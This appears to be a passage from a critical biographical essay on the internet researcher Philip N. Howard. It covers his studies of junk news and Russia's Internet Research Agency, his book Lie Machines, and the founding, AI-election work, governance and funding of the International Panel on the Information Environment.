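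The fiercest dispute came in February 2018, over *Polarization, Partisanship and Junk News Consumption over Social Media in the US* (Narayanan, Barash and colleagues, 2018). The team, which included Howard, studied three months of activity by about 14,000 Twitter users and on 48,000 public Facebook pages. They grouped the users and pages into political communities and checked which communities shared links to sources on a list of junk news sites. On Twitter, a network of Trump supporters shared the widest range of these sources and circulated more junk news than all the other groups combined. On Facebook, pages of the extreme right did the same.

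Some entries on the list were hard to defend. Nieman Lab's *The far right sharing fake news or conservatives sharing conservative journalism* (2018) noted that the list put the conservative magazine *National Review*, the *New York Daily News* and the polling site Rasmussen Reports alongside sites that invented stories about occult rituals. Erik Wemple, the *Washington Post*'s media critic, thought the researchers had misclassified several right-wing sites. If so, he wrote, the study may have "merely caught conservatives sharing conservative journalism", and its finding against Trump supporters would result from how the list classified sites.

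Howard defended the list that week in an interview with the news company McClatchy, saying that "anybody in their right mind" would call such sites extremist, sensationalist or conspiratorial. That does not answer the objection about *National Review*. The 2019 article gave a better answer. A partisan slant alone did not make a source junk, so Fox News and the left-leaning *Huffington Post* were both left off the list. The list also included left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats. The coders agreed closely, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they could still have shared a bias, so the score does not refute Wemple. Rerunning the analysis without the disputed sites would be a better check.

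Other evidence suggests that the team was right about which side shared more fake news. The political scientists Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker used a narrower list of fake news sites and also found that conservatives shared more from them in 2016. As Reason (2019) pointed out, most fake news that year favoured Trump, so conservatives may simply have had more of it aimed at them. Age mattered too, and older liberals shared a good deal. Several newspapers overstated the Oxford result. Schenk (2018), in *Oxford Study Does NOT Prove Right-Wingers Share and Believe More Fake News*, objected that the study did not support many of the headlines. The study measured what people shared, which is a poor guide to what they believed.

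### Russia's Internet Research Agency

Howard's most prominent study examined the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online. Facebook, Twitter and Google had already traced accounts to the company, so the study avoided the problem of detecting bots. The platforms gave data on these accounts to the Senate Intelligence Committee, which passed it to outside researchers. Howard, two Oxford colleagues and two analysts from the firm Graphika published their findings in December 2018 as *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012–2018*.

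In "The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018", Howard and his colleagues found that Russia's Internet Research Agency had begun targeting Americans on Twitter by 2013 and later spread to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Its ordinary posts reached far more people than its advertisements, which had received most of the press attention. Users liked its Facebook posts almost 39 million times and its Instagram posts about 185 million times. The agency urged black Americans to boycott the 2016 election or gave them wrong voting instructions, and it encouraged right-wing voters to be more confrontational. It posted more after the election, especially on Instagram.

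Most newspapers repeated the report's statement that over 30 million users had shared the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017. The report also counted just under 31 million shares on Facebook. Because the two numbers are so close, the 30 million probably refers to shares rather than users, and one person could account for dozens of them.

None of these numbers is evidence that anybody changed their mind, and later studies that looked for such changes did not find them. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) followed about 1,200 American Twitter users in late 2017 and found that contact with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on political attitudes or behaviour. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of nearly 1,500 Americans to the Twitter accounts they followed in 2016. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the agency's posts, and most of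 them were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

Both studies covered only Twitter, while most of the engagement that Howard's team counted was on Facebook and Instagram. Their samples may also have been too small to detect a slight fall in turnout among black voters, one of the agency's main targets. Even so, the studies make it unlikely that the Russian posts persuaded many people. The Oxford report remains good evidence of what the agency tried to do.

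### *Lie Machines*

Howard brought this research together in *Lie Machines* (Yale University Press, 2020). He describes a lie machine as a system of people, organisations and software that spreads a political falsehood until many voters have heard it and some believe it. It has three parts. Politicians, governments or their agents produce the lie. Social media platforms distribute it, with help from bots and paid commentators. Consultants then market it, using personal data to choose who should see which version. In discussing this marketing, Howard returns to the data-mining firms he had studied around 2000.

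He argued that Russia and China had tried these techniques on their own citizens before using them abroad, and that India, Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela had followed them in targeting foreign voters. He also discussed cases from Myanmar, Brazil, Poland and Hungary. Because the parts depend on one another, he thought breaking the links between them was more promising than refuting lies one at a time. He repeated his proposals from *Pax Technica* on disclosure and data donation, and also proposed regular audits of the platforms' algorithms.

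The book is strong on how these operations work and weaker on what they achieve. Howard made his boldest estimate of their power in 2018, in evidence for a High Court challenge to the Brexit referendum. He calculated that the Vote Leave campaign's illegal overspending on online advertisements had won over more than 800,000 voters, enough to change the result. Judges refused to let the case go ahead. The calculation depended on assumed rates of persuasion, which other researchers dispute. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections was zero. Referendums leave more room for persuasion because voters have less party loyalty to guide them, but 800,000 is still a large number to infer without measuring how anyone voted.

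### Honours and testimony

Howard's main public honours date from these years, when governments were looking for people who could explain online manipulation. According to Howard, the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, gave him its 2018 Democracy Prize. He does not give the citation, but the prize was probably for his work on propaganda. *Foreign Policy* magazine included him among its Global Thinkers, he says for founding the social scientific study of how people make fake news. The OII's version of the citation replaces fake news with "the global information environment", which is closer to how he now describes his field. The OII also calls *Lie Machines* "prize-winning" but does not name the prize.

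His best-documented legislative appearance was before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 1 August 2018, four months before the report on the Russian agency came out. In *Testimony of Philip N. Howard, Oxford University*, he told senators that junk news had circulated more widely in the United States than in any other country his team had studied, and that it was concentrated in swing states.

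## Founding and leading the International Panel on the Information Environment

From 2021, Howard worked on setting up a body that could speak for the whole field. When he testified to the Senate in 2018, he could present only his own team's research.

### From the Nobel summit to Zurich

His partner was Sheldon Himelfarb, who had worked in peacebuilding rather than internet research. According to the IPIE's *Sheldon Himelfarb*, he had advised a member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, produced documentaries and founded PeaceTech Lab, which he spun out of the United States Institute of Peace in 2014 to give peacemakers data and media tools. Around the first Nobel Prize Summit, in spring 2021, the two men called for an "Intergovernmental Panel on the Information Environment". They later replaced "Intergovernmental" with "International", which greatly affects how the organisation works.

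The founders modeled the IPIE on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988, whose scientists review published research and report what is known and how firmly. A founding statement in The Guardian Nigeria's *Global disinformation experts launch Int'l Panel on Information Environment* said the IPIE would do the same for misinformation, and that its members would include data scientists, psychologists, anthropologists, journalists and humanitarians. In the Boston Globe essay *Global information wars are a threat to the planet*, the founders said the panel should be neutral and independent and should include researchers from Russia.

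Howard gave his reasons in a September 2023 Foreign Press interview, *The Global Information Environment is at Risk*. Regulators who asked what to do about misinformation got dozens of answers, he said, and half came from industry and involved self-regulation. If researchers could agree on the problems and the remedies, they could approach regulators "with a united voice". He admitted they could not do so yet, because the data were poor and claims about cause and effect were hard to defend.

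The IPCC belongs to its member governments, whose delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. The IPIE's founders did not want member states in charge. Himelfarb told the same interviewer that governments were using information as a weapon and interfering in other countries' elections. A government can hardly be a fair judge of a report on its own propaganda. Technology firms would have a similar conflict of interest, and they had been giving researchers less and less access to their data.

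The comparison with climate science is imperfect because climate scientists have long shared a temperature record, while Howard conceded that his colleagues still used many different definitions of a healthy information environment. The IPIE therefore had to build agreement on what to measure as well as what the measurements meant.

Thirty scientists met at Oxford in September 2022 to draft a mission statement and a procedure for reaching consensus, and a larger group continued the planning in Costa Rica in February 2023. The founders launched the IPIE that May at the Nobel Prize Summit in Washington, with more than 200 affiliated researchers, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023) at Cambridge. They registered it as a charity in the canton of Zurich the same year.

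The panel released its first report, on ways to counter misinformation on social media, at about the time of its launch. Himelfarb said the team had looked at some 5,000 studies and found a consensus that labelling content works but none on content moderation, although policymakers had focused on removing posts quickly. Howard said the two measures with good support were labels and providing accurate information. He added that the evidence had not settled the separate question of whether governments should require them.

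### From chair to President

According to the Oxford Martin School's *International Panel on the Information Environment launches at 2023 Nobel Prize Summit* (2023), Howard chaired the IPIE at its launch and Himelfarb was executive director of the Secretariat, its staff office. Both still had those titles in the September interview. In 2024 the IPIE's website listed Howard as co-founder and chief executive and Himelfarb as co-founder and chair. By February 2025 the organisation was calling Howard its President.

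The Org, a directory of company staff, dates Howard's presidency to January 2024. A directory entry is weak evidence, but this one fits the other dates. Howard probably stepped down as chair around the turn of 2024, when the new foundation was being legally established. He probably became President either at the same time or within about a year, after first holding the title "chief executive". The IPIE's current profile still lists him as President, and Himelfarb still chairs the trustees.

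Himelfarb's board governs the foundation. Its members serve three-year terms, approve the budget and oversee ethics and finances, according to the IPIE's *Transparency & Accountability*. Howard is not a trustee, but as President he leads the organisation and represents it in public. His earlier title suggests that he also manages its daily business. Sebastián Valenzuela, a communication scholar at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, is Chief Science Officer.

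### How an assessment comes about

The IPIE has about ten staff in Zurich and relies on outside academics for most of its science. Researchers apply to become affiliates, and there are now more than 500 in 75 countries. Standing committees oversee methodology, ethics and membership. The last of these recruits affiliates and advises on who should join which project, according to the IPIE's *Membership Committee*. The chairs of the committees and scientific panels meet monthly.

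Temporary scientific panels produce most of the assessments. A senior researcher chairs each panel, which covers one topic, such as child protection, climate science or AI in peacebuilding. A panel normally publishes a synthesis report, which reviews the research at length, and a summary of a few pages for policymakers. The IPIE also publishes technical papers based on new data.

The IPIE's first panel on AI dealt with audits, meaning outside inspections of an AI system and its effects. Wendy Hui Kyong Chun of Simon Fraser University led the panel, which deliberated for nine months. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out its four requirements. Auditors should be independent and well qualified, and they should have full access to models and data. They should consider effects worldwide, including on the workers and places that supply the raw materials, and they should publish their findings.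 The panel agreed on what a good audit would look like, but nobody had yet tested whether such audits prevent harm, and the panel complained that the field had no accepted standards.

### Generative AI in 50 elections

The IPIE's most widely reported work on AI concerned the 2024 elections, in the first big election year after tools such as ChatGPT became popular. Its researchers asked what generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, meant for the running of elections and for voter participation.

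For the IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), a team under the consulting scientist Inga Trauthig searched media reports from all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. They recorded each political use of generative AI as an incident, noting who was behind it and how they used the technology. A scientific panel vetted the results.

They found 215 incidents in 40 of the 50 countries. Nine in ten involved creating content, such as audio messages, videos or social media posts. Candidates and parties produced 25 percent of the incidents, foreign actors 20 percent and other known sources 9 percent. The source of the remaining 46 percent was unknown, so the true foreign share could be from 20 to 66 percent.

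The most quoted figure is that 69 percent of the incidents, or about 148, had a harmful role. The paper's more careful wording is that they "were described as" harmful, so the figure reflects how people portrayed the incidents at the time and does not measure damage. Journalists are also far more likely to report a faked recording of a candidate than a party office drafting leaflets with a chatbot, which probably makes the harmful share too high and the total too low. Some of the ten countries with no recorded incidents may have had fewer reporters looking for them.

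Other researchers who relied on public reports faced the same limit. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines two projects that tracked uses of generative AI in the 2024 elections. It covers only uses that became public, yet its list of types includes informing voters and ordinary campaigning alongside disinformation and impersonation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases from one such tracker and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

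People have drawn opposite conclusions from the IPIE's count. In its press release, the IPIE described the use of generative AI as widespread. The civil society alliance CIVICUS wrote of "just 215 instances" in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, although it wrongly treated all of them as deepfake disinformation. An average of about four incidents per country sounds low for an election year, but nobody can say whether 215 reported cases is a lot without knowing how many campaign messages people made with AI and how many without it.

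In the press release, the IPIE (2025) acknowledged that the effect of generative AI on any particular election "remains difficult to measure", but concluded that it was now used in campaigns around the world. The data support that conclusion, but not Trauthig's comment in the same release that harmful misuse had largely eclipsed the technology's potential benefits, because a database of news reports contains little about benefits that were not considered newsworthy.

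### What the experts expect

Since 2023 the IPIE has also surveyed researchers every year about the countries they study. In the first survey, 54 percent of 289 respondents expected the information environment in those countries to get worse. The share rose to 63 percent in the IPIE's *Expert Survey on the Global Information Environment 2024* (2024), which drew on 412 researchers from 66 countries, and to 72 percent in its *Trust Under Threat* (2025), which drew on 438 researchers from 76 countries. The Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026* (2026) put it at about three in four of 470 experts across 71 countries.

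The respondents have consistently worried about who controls the channels of information. In 2024 they were most concerned about the owners of social media platforms, governments and politicians. In 2025, three-quarters rated the platforms' lack of accountability a big or extreme threat. Unaccountable platforms were again the top concern in 2026, ahead of generative AI, although worry about AI, especially AI-generated video, had grown. The organisers also raised the newer issue of how AI summaries in search engines affect traffic to news sites and the range of views people see.

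Part of the upward trend may be noise. If the samples were random, the rise from 63 to 72 percent would be larger than chance usually produces, but the rise from 72 to about 75 would not. But the samples are not random. For the 2025 survey, the IPIE found people through published articles, professional associations, academic networks and targeted invitations. Of those, 17 percent replied, which implies that it approached roughly 2,600 people. Researchers who are alarmed about the subject may well be more likely to reply.

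Even a survey with a perfect sample would measure only opinions. A majority predicting decline four years in a row does not establish how far conditions have declined, or whether they have declined at all. To find out, researchers would have to track things like the share of false stories in what people read or the number of independent news outlets in a country.

Problems in the respondents' own working lives may also make their answers more pessimistic. In 2025 a third said they censored themselves on social media because of career concerns, and nearly a quarter feared losing their funding. Lack of money had overtaken lack of data as the main obstacle to their research. The IPIE set up a separate group, described in its *Scientific Panel on Indexing the Information Environment*, to work on indexes of the quality and reliability of information sources. Until such measures exist, the surveys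 are most useful for showing which threats specialists think deserve attention.

### Howard's views on AI

Howard is both President and an editor of these surveys, so his opinions are easily confused with the organisation's findings. His most strongly stated opinion is that AI needs independent inspection to a common global standard. In the IPIE's *World Leaders Must Deliver on Global Transparency Standards at Paris AI Summit* (2025), he said that trust in AI "is engineered through global, independent audits", and he compared AI to oil and tobacco, industries that governments regulate to prevent catastrophic harm. He called an unaudited AI system "a global threat" and wanted its whole production mapped, from mineral mining to algorithmic decisions.

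Much of this repeated the work of the audit panel, whose leader, Chun, had drawn the same comparison with oil and tobacco two months earlier. The statement about a global threat went further than the panel's four requirements and, taken literally, would cover a spam filter. Howard presumably meant large systems with many users, but he did not suggest a threshold, which a regulator would have to set. He also expected audits to produce trust, although by the panel's own account auditors then had no shared standard to apply.

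In October 2025 the journalist Enock Sithole quoted Howard in *Rising alarm in the information environment* on the finding that experts rated search engines more favourably than social media. Howard took this as a sign that "the technology is not inherently the issue" and that its effects depend on how people govern it and fit it into society. He had held a similar view since his early articles.

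The survey result only weakly supports this view. Google runs both the leading search engine and YouTube under much the same laws, so the better rating for search could just as easily come from differences in how the two products work. His case for governance is stronger when he cites a specific failure. In the 2023 interview, for example, he said the European Commission's code of conduct for platforms had at one point looked likely to include fines but ended up voluntary, and companies then did not take part as they had promised.

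### Two kinds of independence

By 2024 the United Nations was also considering a scientific body for AI. The IPIE's *AI Audits Key to Governance* (2024), a response to a UN advisory group, argued that the IPIE was already meeting the need for an independent, expert-led body like the IPCC. It stressed that the IPIE took no money from national governments and offered the organisation's help to the UN.

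The member states set up their own panel all the same. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to summarise research every year without prescribing policy. According to Inquirer Plus, the Secretary-General chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 for three years. The panel published a preliminary report in July and plans a full one for 2027. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

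Members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company, but states voted on the list of members, which drew the panel into their disputes. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine's delegate objected to Russia's nominee, saying that the expert helped to manage a leading state-owned bank.

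No government can block one of the IPIE's experts or put its own nominee on a scientific panel, and the panels are free to recommend policies, as Chun's did. But governments do not have to listen to the IPIE. The UN panel's members presented their first findings to governments in Geneva within a week of publication, at a meeting the Assembly had created for the purpose. The IPIE has to win that sort of audience each time, through briefings, press releases and invitations to summits.

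The two bodies also answer to different people. States can object on the record to the UN panel's membership and vote against it. The IPIE's trustees and committees choose its experts from researchers who have signed up to its mission, and outsiders have no say. That is normal for a charity, but it makes the IPIE's claim to speak for world science harder to check. The UN panel's seven subjects now include "human rights, information and democracy", according to the United Nations (2026). On AI, at least, governments need the IPIE less for a general overview than they did in 2023. The IPIE is better placed to do narrower studies, particularly of what governments do to the information environment.

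### Money and outside interests

The IPIE receives no government money and depends heavily on private foundations. It names Carnegie, Ford, Knight and Oak as its largest funders, and lists Hewlett and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund among its other partners. It publishes the proportion of its funding that each contributes. PricewaterhouseCoopers examined its 2024 accounts under the Swiss standard for a "limited statutory examination", which is less thorough than a full audit.

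The IPIE's independence from industry is also a matter of degree. The trustees include John Momoh, who runs the Nigerian broadcaster Channels TV, and in March 2025 the IPIE (2025) added Susan Doniz, then chief information and data officer of the Walt Disney Company. Both companies own news outlets, which are part of what the IPIE assesses. However, neither trustee comes from a social media platform, and two trustees cannot control a board of seven.

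Howard discloses his own commercial interests in an integrity statement on his Oxford Internet Institute profile. He co-founded Pattrn.AI Analytics and Intelligence, an Oxford University spin-off through which he advises public agencies on strategy. The Org lists him as the company's chief executive since April 2021, the month after he stepped down as the institute's director. He has also been paid to advise UNICEF, the UN children's agency. He advised the European Commission and governments and legislatures in Canada, Britain and the United States without pay.

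Howard's roles create a possible conflict of interest. As President of the IPIE, he urges public bodies to take AI oversight more seriously, and he also advises public bodies as clients through Pattrn.AI. There is no sign that the firm has shaped any IPIE assessment, and the scientific panels have their own chairs. But his connection to the firm is disclosed on Oxford's website and not in his IPIE profile, where an official reading an IPIE report would be more likely to look.

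The integrity statement also shows that Ford, Hewlett and Omidyar Network have supported Howard's academic research. All three have also supported the IPIE, Omidyar with a grant for AI research that is listed in the IPIE's *Announcements*. Few foundations fund work on misinformation, so some overlap was likely. Still, Howard helped create the IPIE so that policymakers would not have to rely on any one team, and it shares some funders with his own team.
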